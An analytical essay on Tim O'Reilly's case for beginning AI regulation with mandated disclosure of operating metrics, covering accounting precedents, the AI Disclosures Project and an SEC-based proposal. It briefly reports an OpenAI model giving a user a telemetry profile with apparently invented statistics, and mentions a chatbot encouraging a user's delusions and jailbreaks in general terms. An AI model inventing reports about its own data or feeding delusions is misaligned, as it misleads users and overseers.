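# Tim O'Reilly's case for beginning AI regulation with mandated disclosure

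## The 2023 essay and its argument

Disclosure-first regulation is the view that the first legal duty on AI companies should be to report how they run and control their systems, and that other rules should follow from what regulators learn. Tim O'Reilly, founder of the technical publisher O'Reilly Media and a visiting professor at University College London, argued for it in *You Can't Regulate What You Don't Understand* (2023). He modeled it on financial accounting, in which companies publish their finances in a standard form, a regulator enforces the form, and outside auditors check the figures. O'Reilly wanted the same for operating metrics, the numbers AI companies track to manage their products.

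OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT on November 30, 2022, and by January more than 100 million people were using it (Murray, 2023). On March 22, 2023, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, published an open letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023). It called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. Dozens of organizations had also issued principles for AI. O'Reilly objected that these principles stated goals but not how to measure whether they were met. A company could promise to avoid unfair bias without saying what it does when a face-recognition system is less accurate for some skin colors.

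O'Reilly's list of his writings dates the essay to April 14, 2023. The copy on Radar, his company's online publication, is dated June 15, which the list gives as the date of three follow-up pieces. June 15 cannot be right for the essay, because ArnoldIT's *AI Legislation* (2023), a blog post from April 20, quotes it at length.

### How financial reporting works

In the United States, Generally Accepted Accounting Principles (GAAP) are the detailed rules for how a company values and reports each line of its financial statements. Congress gave the power to set them to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the agency it created in 1934 to protect investors. Since 1973, however, the SEC has treated the standards written by the Financial Accounting Standards Board (FASB), a private nonprofit, as authoritative. The SEC (2003) reaffirmed this arrangement after Congress tightened the law,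 and kept a right to overrule the board that it has rarely used.

Public companies must then file reports that follow the rules. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Private Sector* (2025), a company files its annual report, Form 10-K, within 60 to 90 days after its financial year ends, a quarterly report within 40 to 45 days after each quarter, and a Form 8-K within four business days of any major event. The law does not require privately held companies to follow GAAP, but many do, partly because lenders expect it.

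An outside auditor examines the annual statements and gives an opinion on whether they present the company's position fairly under GAAP. The opinion offers reasonable assurance rather than a guarantee, because auditors check only a sample of transactions, many of the figures are estimates, and much of the evidence comes from the managers being audited. Auditors also do not judge whether the company's strategy is good. An AI auditor working the same way would confirm that a company had counted its harmful outputs correctly, but someone else would have to decide whether the count was tolerable. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which Congress created after the accounting frauds of the early 2000s, inspects the auditors themselves, but O'Reilly's sketch includes no equivalent body.

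### From existing metrics to a first rule

O'Reilly begins with alignment, the problem of making AI systems act on human values. OpenAI had written that these systems must match human intentions and values, and he asks whether that means the values of idealists, of a company bound to put its shareholders first, or of criminals. He offers no solution, but argues that alignment will be impossible "without robust institutions for disclosure and auditing", because a society that wants good outcomes has to choose metrics with those outcomes in mind and then check the results.

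O'Reilly next points out that AI companies already measure and control their systems. They use reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's ratings of a model's answers steer its training away from hate speech and other bad behavior. They collect huge amounts of data on how people use the products. They "red team" the models, attacking them on purpose to find weaknesses, and they filter the output and harden the systems against prompts meant to bypass their restrictions. Outsiders see almost none of this, and what they do see comes out haphazardly, in a research paper, an earnings call or a whistleblower's account, so nobody can compare one company with another or this year with last.

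O'Reilly thinks regulators in that position will do what language models do when they lack facts, which is to make up something plausible. Their rules will sound sensible but not work. He gives no example, but a later article, *Shaping new norms for AI*, cites Britain's Locomotive Act of 1865, which limited self-propelled vehicles to 4 miles an hour in the country and 2 in towns, and required a man with a red flag to walk 60 yards ahead. The law stood for 31 years. This is decent evidence that a clumsy early rule can outlive its reasons, but it doesn't show whether Parliament would have written a better rule if the makers of steam carriages had been required to report to regulators.

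O'Reilly therefore proposes that regulators start by requiring detailed, regular and comparable disclosure of the measurement and control methods that developers already use. An independent standards body would specify what must be disclosed, as FASB does for financial accounts. Agencies like the SEC would enforce the requirements, and auditors with real access would check the disclosures. O'Reilly defends starting from companies' own practice by noting that medieval merchants devised their bookkeeping to run their own ventures, long before any state required it.

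The essay is unclear about the order of events. In one passage regulators begin by mandating disclosure; in another the companies first agree on a set of metrics, and regulators formalize the best practices later. O'Reilly also says that disclosure is in the companies' own interest, which raises the question of why it would have to be mandated. He wants both the metrics companies use now and new ones that someone would have to design to measure good outcomes for society. Mandating disclosure of the existing metrics would lead to the new ones only if someone noticed what the existing ones leave out.

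O'Reilly also proposes three additions to periodic reports. He suggests a public ledger of incidents involving language models, an idea he borrows from the AI safety researcher Heather Frase. He would allow testing by outside laboratories, on the model of Underwriters Laboratories, the nonprofit whose safety mark on electrical goods is voluntary but widespread because customers trust it. He would also extend the duty to disclose to companies much smaller than those that file with the SEC.

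The exceptions O'Reilly allows are substantial, though they come near the end of the essay. National security and "one way door" decisions, Jeff Bezos's phrase for choices that are very hard to reverse, may call for rules unrelated to existing management practice. O'Reilly's example of a one way door is the spread of small models that run on a laptop, which nobody can recall once they are released. Here he accepts "regulation from without that runs ahead of existing industry practices". He also accepts the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan's point that harms to society as a whole need to be measured over longer periods and more broadly than companies normally do.

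O'Reilly replies that those wider harms are hard to foresee. He asks whether a pause on the assembly line in 1908 would have shown anyone how mass production was about to change the world. It probably would not have, but neither would monthly operating figures from the Ford plant, so the comparison weakens the case for reporting companies' internal metrics about as much as it weakens the case for a pause. He gave a better answer in a piece the Rockefeller Foundation published later in 2023, where he argued that once companies report in a common form, outsiders can see what those companies are not measuring.

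### What follows from not understanding

Many people in 2023 agreed that governments did not understand AI but drew opposite conclusions. The signatories of the pause letter wrote of systems that "no one – not even their creators – can understand, predict, or reliably control". They wanted laboratories to pause the training of models more powerful than GPT-4, but not other AI development, while the laboratories and independent experts jointly wrote safety protocols. They also asked for new regulators and an auditing system, so they partly agree with O'Reilly about institutions, but they disagree with him about what companies may do in the meantime.

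The Adam Smith Institute's *We can't regulate if we don't know*, an undated reply to a US president's call for new AI laws, argues the opposite. It says that nobody knows what AI will be good for or what harm it may do, and that planning requires some estimate of costs and benefits. It concludes that the government should keep to the general law, against killing, libel, incitement and the like, and let experiment in the market reveal the rest. The think tank was not answering O'Reilly, and its argument applies less to a reporting rule than to most other kinds, since a legislator can ask for information without first forecasting what AI is worth, though its author would presumably still object to the cost.

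Ignorance about AI does not by itself favor disclosure over other policies, so O'Reilly's case also depends on who is ignorant. The pause signatories say that even AI's creators do not understand it, and the Adam Smith Institute likewise denies that developers clearly know where the technology is going. O'Reilly instead places the ignorance with regulators and treats the companies as having working knowledge that a rule could make them share. If the other two are right, mandated reports would give regulators numbers but little understanding. A regulator would learn how often a model failed the company's tests, but not why it failed or what it would do in situations nobody had tested.

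Developers in 2023 probably understood their models only in part. They could not explain much of what went on inside them, but they knew which safeguards they had tried and how often those failed, and regulators mostly did not. This supports a modest version of O'Reilly's argument, that companies should report because they know more than anyone else.

O'Reilly writes that AI systems "do what they are told", at least for now, and that companies quickly retrain them when the results disappoint, so the public needs to know what the systems are being told. He makes a similar point in the Rockefeller piece, where he says it takes humans to draw bad behavior out of a model. If a system reliably follows instructions, disclosing its instructions and targets comes close to disclosing its behavior; otherwise, the disclosure shows only what the company intended and what it happened to catch. By saying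 "for now", O'Reilly concedes that systems could stop doing what they are told, and incidents since then have tested his premise.

Putting disclosure first also assumes that taking time to learn does little harm, or at least that any harm in the meantime is reversible. O'Reilly acknowledges that this is sometimes false by making an exception for one-way doors, or decisions that can't be undone. Someone who thinks that training the next large model is a one-way door can accept nearly everything in the essay and still sign the pause letter. A government can also do several things at once. *Frontier AI Regulation*, published in July 2023, has almost the same premise, that regulators must understand a field to improve it. But it includes both mandatory disclosure and direct audits of companies against safety standards, and doesn't suggest that one must wait for the other.

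### Knowing what to ask for

Guha, Lawrence and colleagues observe in *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* that an agency needs less expertise to require disclosure than to license. A licensing agency has to write specific standards, whereas an agency requiring disclosure can demand everything "relevant" or "material" and leave the company to collect it. They also note that agencies still need to know what information to request, which is hard without already having some view into the companies.

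The evidence comes from the US government's attempt to list its own uses of AI. A 2020 executive order required federal agencies to publish inventories, but at most half of the agencies that demonstrably used AI did so. Customs and Border Protection declined to count its facial scanning as AI. An earlier inventory had taken a Stanford team of about 30 students more than a year. These public agencies had trouble defining AI even for a task that looks easy.

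Open-ended requests can also produce vague disclosures, as company annual reports show. *The AI Risk Observatory* (2026), a study of what these reports disclose about AI, found that the volume of risk disclosure grew faster than its quality, and that general or ambiguous mentions were the most common kind. Companies may have been signaling awareness to regulators and investors, or avoiding specifics that could expose them to lawsuits. Either explanation supports O'Reilly's insistence on detailed standards rather than a bare duty to report whatever matters.

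O'Reilly's way around the problem is to have companies report the metrics they already use to run their products, so that regulators need not invent their own. This is the cleverest part of the proposal but also the most vulnerable to criticism, because companies choose metrics to suit their own purposes. O'Reilly made this point himself that June in an essay on corporate governance, arguing that executives whose pay depends on the share price are poor guardians against a company's pursuit of it, and that social goals become an afterthought. Reports of existing metrics would usefully show what a company is pursuing, but they would omit anything it had never thought to measure.

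Regulators who learn from companies may also absorb their assumptions. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026), a study of US Senate hearings in 2023 and 2024, found that industry witnesses frequently presented AI development as unavoidable, and traced how this affected senators' view of their own role. Neither OpenAI's Sam Altman nor Senator Richard Blumenthal would consider rules to slow the technology, although both spoke of grave dangers. O'Reilly could fairly reply that audited figures in a fixed format leave less room for persuasion than speeches do.

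Outsiders can at least draft a first list of what to disclose. O'Reilly's *Preliminary Thoughts on the White House Executive Order on AI* offers "off-the-cuff" suggestions, including how a provider handles complaints, how well its fixes for red-team findings work over time, and how much energy its models use. None of these requires deep knowledge of a model's internals. Guha and colleagues also think figures on performance and testing help users more than facts about how a system was built, since researchers still struggle to say how a given choice of training data shapes behavior.

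### Reception

The essay drew little published debate. The Living Library, a site that collects writing on governance, reposted the essay's opening paragraphs without comment. At a Cambridge event in October 2023, *AI and the Attention Economy* (2023), O'Reilly and the writer John Naughton discussed what technology companies should disclose. O'Reilly and his collaborators did most of the later work to develop the essay's argument, notably in the AI Disclosures Project. The one clear case of direct criticism is the blog post of April 20.

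Stephen Arnold found the idea interesting but did not believe it would work. He wrote that self-regulation fails, citing a history of the American auditing profession, the collapse of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, and $1.1 billion in SEC penalties on 16 Wall Street firms that had not kept proper records. He expected AI companies to overwhelm the government with lawyers because so much money was at stake.

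Some of this criticism doesn't apply to O'Reilly's proposal, since he asks for mandatory reports and a regulator to enforce them. The Wall Street penalties even support both sides, because the firms broke a record-keeping rule and an agency had the power to punish them and used it. The history of auditing is harder to reconcile with his argument. Auditors were part of the American system long before the frauds of the early 2000s, and Congress still had to create an independent board to oversee them.

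## Turning company metrics into a common standard

Laboratories test AI models before release, but O'Reilly worries more about what happens afterwards, when a company runs the model as a product and has to make money from it. In *AI regulation*, O'Reilly (2025) compares a policy built on model tests to leaving road safety to the agency that runs crash tests, with no driving licenses, speed limits or traffic police. He would rather know how much a company spends on safety, where it has deployed its safety tools, how many attempts to evade its safeguards it records, and how many succeed. He thinks these figures would be more useful than any disclosure of what a model can do.

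He also expects some of the harm to come from the companies themselves, while most safety work focuses on outsiders misusing a model. His example is persuasion. Developers now treat a model's ability to persuade people as a risk and try to keep it low, but a company that depended on advertising would have a reason to increase it, and could do so months after the model had passed its tests.

### What the accounts of Google and Amazon left out

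O'Reilly was asking for operating metrics before ChatGPT existed. His list of writings, *AI, Algorithms, Antitrust, and the Economy*, includes a 2021 report on how the rules for annual reports help large technology companies conceal their market power. He wrote it with the economists Mariana Mazzucato and Ilan Strauss and their colleague Josh Ryan-Collins. Companies disclose little in their annual 10-K reports about services that users get for free, so the four proposed in *Regulating Big Tech* (Mazzucato, Strauss and colleagues, 2023) that large platforms report the operating metrics they use internally, such as monthly active users, and include their free products. Platforms would also have to explain how they make money from users' attention and data, and report results for each product.

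This rested on a theory about how platforms age. *Rising Tide Rents and Robber Baron Rents* (O'Reilly, 2024) uses the economists' term "rent" for income above the competitive rate, which a firm can collect when it has more power or information than others, or owns something they lack. While the internet was growing, Google and Amazon earned high profits by finding people the best result. Then growth slowed. Nearly 80% of American adults were online by 2011, and the share was 83% in both 2013 and 2014. The companies began to make more money from their existing users and suppliers, mainly by putting paid results above the ones their own algorithms ranked best. A typical page of Amazon search results came to include 16 ads and four unpaid results. The most-clicked sponsored products cost 17% more than the alternatives and ranked 33% lower by Amazon's own measures of quality, price and popularity.

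In *Behind the Clicks*, Rock, Strauss and colleagues (2023) studied Amazon search results from 2023 and found that products placed more prominently on the page got more clicks, even when they cost more or had worse ratings. Among the top five results, four of which were typically advertisements, neither a higher price nor lower relevance made a significant difference to clicks. They infer that shoppers take what Amazon shows them first instead of searching for the best option, so Amazon can charge sellers for the position.

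In the last quarter of 2023, Amazon's online sales grew 9% from a year earlier, its fees from sellers 20% and its advertising revenue 27%. Investors could see from its financial reports that a growing share of revenue came from suppliers, but not how Amazon had changed its product rankings to bring that about. In an essay that O'Reilly Media published in spring 2026, O'Reilly asks what would have happened if someone had recorded "what good looks like" before the decline began. He wants AI companies to start reporting early, while they are still competing to please their users, so that a later change for the worse would stand out against the earlier figures.

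The Amazon research is a slightly awkward precedent, because O'Reilly's group did it without the mandatory reports it was asking for, using only data on search results and the three most-clicked products. But the study came seven years after Amazon launched the advertising business it examined, and a chatbot would be much harder to study this way, since its conversations are private and each user sees something different. The case for internal metrics is probably stronger for AI than for the shops and search engines that inspired it.

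*OpenAI's Telemetry*, a 2025 post in O'Reilly and Strauss's newsletter, *Asimov's Addendum*, lists numbers that AI companies could report. If conversations grew longer after a company began to sell sponsored answers, the company might be tuning the product to hold people's attention, as social media companies did. Records of how often safety filters were triggered, and by what kind of request, would show whether promised safeguards work in practice. A sudden fall in that rate could mean that the company had loosened the filters. A rise in the rate of false answers after an update would suggest that the company had sacrificed accuracy to make the new version cheaper or faster. A growing share of users clicking on affiliate links would show where the revenue was coming from.

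Each of these changes could also have an innocent cause. Conversations get longer when people use the AI for harder work, and filters trigger less often when fewer people ask for forbidden things. A regulator can use the numbers to decide where to ask questions, roughly as an auditor uses a jump in unpaid invoices.

### What was voluntary in the history of accounting

O'Reilly bases his hope that companies' own numbers could grow into a public standard on the history of bookkeeping, the modern part of which he recounts in *One Year Later* (O'Reilly, 2025). After the stock market crash of 1929, the American Institute of Accountants, a private body, proposed the term "generally accepted accounting principles" to bring order to company reports, which had often misrepresented the finances of firms selling shares. It mostly standardized practices that businesses had developed over centuries to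 manage their own money. The Securities Act of 1933 and the Securities Exchange Act of 1934 then required companies that sold shares to the public to register, and to report their finances truthfully and regularly in a standard format. Congress left the details to the accountants, and various private organizations refined them for four decades, until the Financial Accounting Standards Board (FASB) took over in 1973.

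Merchants kept books because it was profitable, and accountants wrote the standards without a statute prescribing their content. The law did require companies to register and open their accounts to investors. Once the common form existed, it spread further without compulsion, as banks asked for it before lending and buyers before acquiring a business. Tax law, which is compulsory, also shaped the standards.

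O'Reilly writes that accounting systems "were not imposed from without", which is true of bookkeeping but not of public reporting. American companies in the 1920s had centuries of bookkeeping technique, and many still misled their investors. Good internal numbers did not lead to honest public ones until Congress stepped in after a crash. This history supports a mandate and gives little reason to expect AI companies to agree on common reports by themselves. It also suggests an answer to the question of sequence that the 2023 essay left open. In accounting, a rough private list came first, then a law requiring reports, then forty years of work on the details. Regulators would not need a finished standard to begin, though forty years would be a long time to spend refining one for a field that changes as fast as AI.

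### What a standard would have to fix

Suppose a chatbot company handles 10 million conversations in a quarter. Its automatic filter flags 40,000 of them, and staff who read those find 2,000 harmful outputs. The company could report several different rates from the same figures.

| What the company counts | Calculation | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful outputs per conversation | 2,000 ÷ 10,000,000 | 0.02% |
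| Harmful outputs per flagged conversation | 2,000 ÷ 40,000 | 5% |
| Conversations with at least one harmful output, if the 2,000 fell in 800 conversations | 800 ÷ 10,000,000 | 0.008% |
| The worst week only, if 1,500 of the 2,000 fell in it | 1,500 ÷ 750,000 | 0.2% |
| All harmful outputs, including an estimate of those the filter missed | 6,980 ÷ 10,000,000 | 0.07% |

The highest rate is 625 times the lowest, even though none of them is false. To make two companies' rates comparable, a standard has to define the event being counted (what is harmful, and whether the unit is an answer or a whole conversation), the denominator, the period and the detection method.

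Detection is the hardest to standardize. The last row supposes that staff also read 20,000 conversations chosen at random from the 9.96 million that the filter passed, and found 10 harmful outputs. Scaled up, that implies the filter missed 4,980, for a total of 6,980. The estimate is rough because it rests on only 10 outputs, and the number missed could plausibly be anywhere from about 2,400 to 9,200. A company that never drew the sample would report 0.02% and look more than three times safer than one that did. Unless the standard prescribes how thoroughly every company must search, it will reward those that search less.

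Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations a developer uses to make a model. Several governments have used it to decide which models need oversight, and US export rules issued in 2025 set a threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> operations. Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025), in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, show that even this physical quantity depends on which parts of development are counted. Developers prepare data, train versions that they later discard, and sometimes train a large "teacher" model whose outputs they use to train a cheaper one. The Chinese company DeepSeek put the direct development cost of its V3 model at under $6 million, but that figure left out the cost of the teacher model.

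Casper and his co-authors would count everything a developer spends on a project except free resources that others have released and work done purely to reduce risks to society. The second exemption keeps safety work from pushing a developer over a regulatory threshold. Developers could abuse both exemptions. A developer could release a half-finished model publicly and then treat it as a free resource, so Casper and his co-authors suggest still counting whatever the same developer released in, say, the previous six months. A developer could also label ordinary improvements as safety work, so they ask for an itemized report with a justification that an auditor can check.

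Casper and colleagues know of only one earlier set of public guidelines, from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of large AI companies. Under those guidelines, companies count only the end-to-end training run and exclude discarded branches, which Casper and colleagues regard as a loophole. One of the three authors works at the Future of Life Institute, which organized the pause letter, so they are not neutral either. Still, this was a small test of O'Reilly's plan to start from industry practice, and the industry's guidelines were narrower than outside critics thought a regulator needed.

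### How far the comparison with money holds

Financial accounts work partly because everything in them, from a factory to a patent, has a value in dollars, so an accountant can add it up. Harm from AI, unlike compute, has no such unit. Nobody knows how many biased hiring recommendations are as harmful as one dangerous piece of medical advice, yet a total of "harmful outputs" counts them equally.

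O'Reilly can answer that a regulator doesn't need a total. The AI Disclosures Project's *Disclosures. I do not think that word means what you think* (2025) says the main benefit of regular and consistent accounts is that readers can compare a company's present with its past. Readers could make the same comparison for an AI company using a dozen separate counts, without adding them together. This seems right for one company over time, but it works less well between companies. A homework tutor for children and a general chatbot receive very different requests, so a lower rate of harm may only reflect who the customers are.

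Investors also study financial reports to decide what to buy or sell, and O'Reilly suspects that this kind of scrutiny would oversee AI companies far more extensively than a central auditing agency could. But investors want to know about profit, and harm to strangers affects profit only when it leads to lawsuits, fines or lost customers. Peter Norvig of Stanford, who reviewed a draft of the 2023 essay, gave O'Reilly the example of software that advises judges on bail. The judge is the user, but the software also affects the accused, their family, the victims of past or future crimes, and society as a whole, which bears the effects of mass imprisonment. A company selling such software would naturally measure whether judges like it, which may not reflect its effects on everyone else.

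O'Reilly's reply, that a common form lets outsiders see what companies are not measuring, is good but limited. In the Rockefeller Foundation's *Tim O'Reilly on the Attention Economy*, he adds that large centralized services could report the number of people using AI to do bad things as easily as any other usage figure. That is plausible for misuse within the service, but not for harm to a rejected job applicant who never learns that an AI read the application and whose harm isn't recorded in any log.

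Companies will be tempted to manipulate any number that matters to a regulator. They could narrow the definition of harm, move risky customers to a separate product, or lower the harm rate by making the model refuse so much that it becomes useless. Asimov's Addendum relies on these being live production figures, which the company needs for its own purposes. This offers some protection, because a company that distorts the figures it uses to make decisions will make worse decisions. However, it could keep one set for itself and another for the regulator, and only an auditor with access to both would notice. Casper and colleagues suggest using two measures that are hard to manipulate together, in their case cost and compute. For harmful outputs, the equivalent might be to report the filter's count, the result of a random sample, and the refusal rate together.

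Companies have long cited trade secrets and users' privacy as reasons for disclosing little, and both concerns are partly genuine. For example, a detailed account of which attacks get past the filters would help attackers. O'Reilly and his colleagues answer that companies need not publish everything, since financial auditors already see records that the public doesn't. The AI Disclosures Project suggests trusted intermediaries, possibly software, and points to tools that let an auditor query data without seeing individual users' records. This would protect secrets, but figures that only an auditor sees can't support the market scrutiny O'Reilly values so highly, so companies would have to publish at least the headline rates.

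Because defining everything at once is difficult, the project advises beginning with a minimal set and letting it grow. It cites Gall's Law, which says that every complex system that works evolved from a simple one that worked. It also cites the defeat of Open Systems Interconnect, an elaborate seven-layer plan for computer networking that most governments backed but that lost to the much simpler protocols of the internet. A first AI report might include only the evasion attempts, their success rate and the spending on safety that O'Reilly asks for. But the internet's protocols spread because each new user gained by adopting them, whereas a company that publishes its failure rate bears the embarrassment while the benefit goes mostly to other people. A minimal standard would therefore still need a law requiring companies to follow it, even though it would be easier to write.

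### What became of the attempt

O'Reilly and Strauss started the AI Disclosures Project in early 2024 to carry out the plan. The Social Science Research Council, which housed the project, described its goal as a framework that could become the basis for "Generally Accepted AI Management Principles". The project would first identify the metrics companies used, then turn the practices of responsible companies into standards for disclosure and auditing.

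In a March 2025 essay, the AI Disclosures Project declared that the time to establish rules for disclosing operating metrics "is now", but later in the same essay it said it was too early to standardize how they are reported. One can hold both views by requiring disclosure now and a common format later, but disclosures without a common format lack the comparability that was the reason for copying accounting. In August, the project reposted one of its first essays, by O'Reilly, with a new foreword admitting that the attempt at a standard language "didn't get very far initially" and attributing this to the youth of the technology.

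The AI Disclosures Project turned to telemetry, the records that computer systems generate automatically as they run. Logs record single events, such as a filter blocking an answer. Traces follow one request through all its steps, such as a user's question, two web searches and an answer with citations. Metrics summarize many events as numbers. Companies already collect these records to keep their services working, so a regulator would be asking for access to existing data. The project's *Year One* announced work on how governments could use the records for confidential outside audits.

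An experiment in Asimov's Addendum shows why the access has to be to actual telemetry. The author asked one of OpenAI's models for the telemetry it held on him and received a detailed profile that listed 24 days of activity in the past month. When he exported his chat records, he counted 29. Most of the other statistics he could check also differed, and he concluded that the model had probably made some of them up. Even with actual telemetry, the problem in the worked example would remain, because a shared file format doesn't settle what the filter should treat as harmful.

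The second change of direction was toward protocols, the agreed rules by which systems exchange information. When a browser requests a page under HTTP, the web's protocol, it sends a line called the user-agent, which names the program. A server may respond differently to Chrome than to curl, a command-line tool. O'Reilly calls this a functional disclosure, because the other party acts on the information immediately and nobody has to file a report. He imagines something similar for AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on someone's behalf. An agent would state whom it represents and what it is allowed to do, and other systems could turn it away if it didn't.

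With access to the records of such exchanges, a regulator could learn which agents contacted which services, under whose authority, how often services refused them, and perhaps what they paid. But programs supply their own user-agent line, and any program can claim to be Chrome. A protocol also records whether an exchange succeeded technically, not whether it went well. AI Engineer's *Observability* notes that an AI system can return 200, HTTP's code for success, and still give a useless answer or take the wrong action. If a chatbot encouraged a user's delusions for three hours, the records would show a series of successful exchanges.

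A protocol also cannot show why a company makes its choices. O'Reilly Media's 2026 essay asks who decides, and on what basis, when ChatGPT shows a user a Booking.com widget instead of one from Airbnb. OpenAI says that commercial considerations play no part, which O'Reilly finds hard to take at face value. The protocol would record that ChatGPT called Booking.com, but the reason lies in OpenAI's internal ranking rules. Finding it would require the kind of operating metrics that O'Reilly asked for in 2023.

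In the same essay, O'Reilly explains why he stopped pressing for disclosure of operating metrics. He and Strauss had hoped to get the metrics into AI governance while governments still wanted to regulate, but that window was "very short". They tried once more in October 2025, through securities law, and then moved on to market design, which means designing rules that lead self-interested parties to produce good results for others. O'Reilly credits the economist Leonid Hurwicz with the field's founding insight, that people won't reliably reveal what they know unless it is in their interest. That insight also fairly describes what went wrong with the disclosure plan, which needed companies to help write the standard but had no law to make them cooperate.

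The AI Disclosures Project kept its name, but none of the four prototypes listed in its *Missing Mechanisms for the Human+AI Economy* is a standard for reporting operating metrics. The prototypes are a format for moving an AI's memory of a user between services, a marketplace for skills that agents can use, a registry of information valuable to agents, and a way for agents to find and message one another. O'Reilly's keynote in San Jose on October 23, 2026, was about the rules for who gets paid and credited in an AI economy.

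## Using securities law to make AI companies disclose

In October 2025, *Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure* (Strauss, O'Reilly and colleagues, 2025) proposed that the SEC extend its existing disclosure rules for public companies to cover AI, without a new standards body. President Trump had recently suggested that public companies report every six months instead of every quarter, and the SEC's chair, Paul Atkins, had argued that they should disclose whatever a reasonable investor would care about. The paper proposed that if quarterly reports were dropped, companies should report important events more fully as they happened. It discloses O'Reilly's stake in the matter as an investor in the Long Term Stock Exchange, whose own proposal may have prompted Trump's.

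Strauss and O'Reilly (2025) put the case to a wider audience in *AI Isn’t a Superintelligence. It's a Market in Need of Disclosure*. They described two competing stories about AI risk, one about a runaway superintelligence and the other about companies chasing profit and market share, and wrote that only the second belongs in corporate filings.

### The cybersecurity rule as a model

Under securities law, a fact is material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable investor would consider it important when deciding whether to invest. The Supreme Court set this test in 1976 and has since refused to replace it with a numerical threshold. Companies consider both how probable an event is and how large its effect would be, and a small sum can be material for reasons other than its size.

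A company must always file an 8-K for some events, such as a bankruptcy, and for others only if it judges them material. In 2023 the SEC added cybersecurity incidents to the second group. Once a company finds an incident material, it has four business days to report it under its own heading, Item 1.05. Companies must also describe in each annual 10-K how they manage cyber risks and who in management and on the board oversees those risks. The SEC adopted these rules after issuing staff guidance in 2011 and a formal statement in 2018.

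Strauss and colleagues would follow the same path for AI. The SEC would start with guidance, which isn't binding but influences what companies file. The guidance would give plain examples of material AI incidents, such as a major outage, a model failure that requires remedies for many customers, or the sudden loss of another company's model that a product depends on. A new 8-K item would give companies a clear place to report such incidents. A standing section of the 10-K would explain where the company uses AI, who is accountable for it, how the company tests and rolls out changes, and which suppliers are essential. Machine-readable tags would let analysts compare companies' answers. The SEC would also prosecute "AI-washing", or exaggerated claims about a company's AI, because Strauss and colleagues think disclosure about cryptocurrency and cybersecurity improved only after enforcement cases.

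They write that the cyber rule "seems to have worked", but the source they cite is the rule itself, which the SEC wrote before any company had filed under it. The precedent shows that the SEC can write such a rule, but the paper offers little evidence that the rule improved what investors learn.

The proposed guidance keeps the 2023 essay's operating metrics but uses them differently. Companies would watch for statistically significant changes in figures such as time spent on a platform, loan denials, harmful outputs and jailbreaks, which are successful attempts to get around a model's safeguards. Their lawyers would then decide whether a change called for a filing. If a chatbot's harmful-output rate doubled but no customers left and nobody sued, the higher rate would still appear in the next regular report under the 2023 plan. Under the proposed guidance, the lawyers could reasonably conclude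 that investors wouldn't care, in which case the company wouldn't disclose the change to the public.

### Business impact or model capability

Many proposed AI rules would apply to a model based on what it can do or how much computing power was used to train it. Strauss and colleagues call such technical thresholds arbitrary. Under their proposal, a company would have to file an 8-K if a change or failure had "a meaningful effect on operations, customers, compliance, or financial results".

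The two approaches cover different companies. A bank whose small, cheap model misprices thousands of loans would have to file, even though the model would fall far below any capability threshold. A developer that trained a model able to help design a biological weapon would have no incident to report while the model stayed on its servers and its business was unaffected. An impact trigger also works only after something has gone wrong. That is tolerable for a mispriced loan, which a bank can correct, but poorly suited to the irreversible decisions for which O'Reilly's 2023 essay reserved stricter rules. Strauss and his co-authors present materiality as an alternative to capability thresholds, but a government could easily use both, since they cover mostly different dangers.

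### Companies that stay private

A requirement to disclose AI information in regular SEC reports would not have covered OpenAI or Anthropic in October 2025. Both were private, and private companies must obey the SEC's rules against fraud but don't file regular reports.

A company with 500 shareholders of record once had to register with the SEC, which pushed Google and Facebook toward the stock market as they grew. The Jumpstart Our Business Startups (JOBS) Act of 2012 raised the threshold to 2,000 shareholders, or 500 who lack the high income or substantial wealth needed to be "accredited" investors. Employees who receive shares as pay don't count. A special purpose vehicle, which pools many people's money into one investment, counts as a single shareholder. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together raised more than $50 billion in venture capital in 2025 without reaching the threshold that would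 have required them to disclose their finances.

Strauss and colleagues would count the investors behind each investment vehicle, narrow the exemption for employees, and make a company register once it had raised, for example, $1 billion privately or had 250 shareholders. They point out that OpenAI was already affecting share prices on public markets, though it had avoided listing there itself. Shares in Shopify, Etsy and the chipmaker AMD rose sharply after their deals with OpenAI, and shareholders had no financial statements from OpenAI to help them judge those deals.

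The cap on private fundraising is probably the most important part of the proposal, because without it a company chooses when its duty to disclose begins. It is also the hardest part to enact. It would affect every large startup, including many that have little to do with AI, so Congress would have to settle an argument about capital markets to get more disclosure from AI companies.

### What the 8-K filings show

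To show that investors lacked information, Strauss and colleagues gathered the AI-related 8-Ks that companies filed between November 1, 2022, and September 18, 2025. They found 7,856 filings by 1,741 companies and had GPT 5 nano, a small OpenAI language model, rate the tone of the 7,440 from which they could extract enough text. It rated 4,952 (66.6%) positive, 1,367 (18.4%) negative and 1,121 (15.1%) neutral.

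They do not report checking these ratings against human readers. A modest error rate would still leave a positive majority, but it could change the two smaller shares substantially.

The positive tone of the filings is harder to interpret. Companies use 8-Ks largely to announce contracts and quarterly results, and they describe these in positive terms whether or not AI is involved. Without ratings of 8-Ks on other subjects, nobody can tell whether the AI filings are unusually positive. A company that files a positive 8-K may also have had no bad news to withhold. The abstract's claim that about two-thirds of the filings avoid negative news therefore goes further than the data allow. A better test would count how many known AI failures at listed companies led to an 8-K.

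Most of the filings concerned commercial deals or financial matters, and few concerned safety. Companies reported most AI-related impacts under Item 8.01, a voluntary catch-all, which suggests that they were unsure where such news belonged and supports the case for a dedicated item. But that item might produce little disclosure from the largest companies. Amazon, Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft and Alphabet together made less than 1% of the filings. An AI failure would have to be enormous to significantly affect any of these companies' earnings, so Strauss and his co-authors rely on the annual 10-K section to cover them.

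They also cite lawsuits by shareholders who say a company misled them about AI, and describe the growth in these suits as nearly exponential. The number rose from 7 in 2023 to 14 in 2024, with 12 in part of 2025, which is not obviously exponential. The SEC's letters to companies are better evidence of a gap in disclosure. Its staff repeatedly asked for more specifics about AI than companies had given, so the regulator evidently thought the reports lacked detail.

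### Anthropic's prospectus as a test

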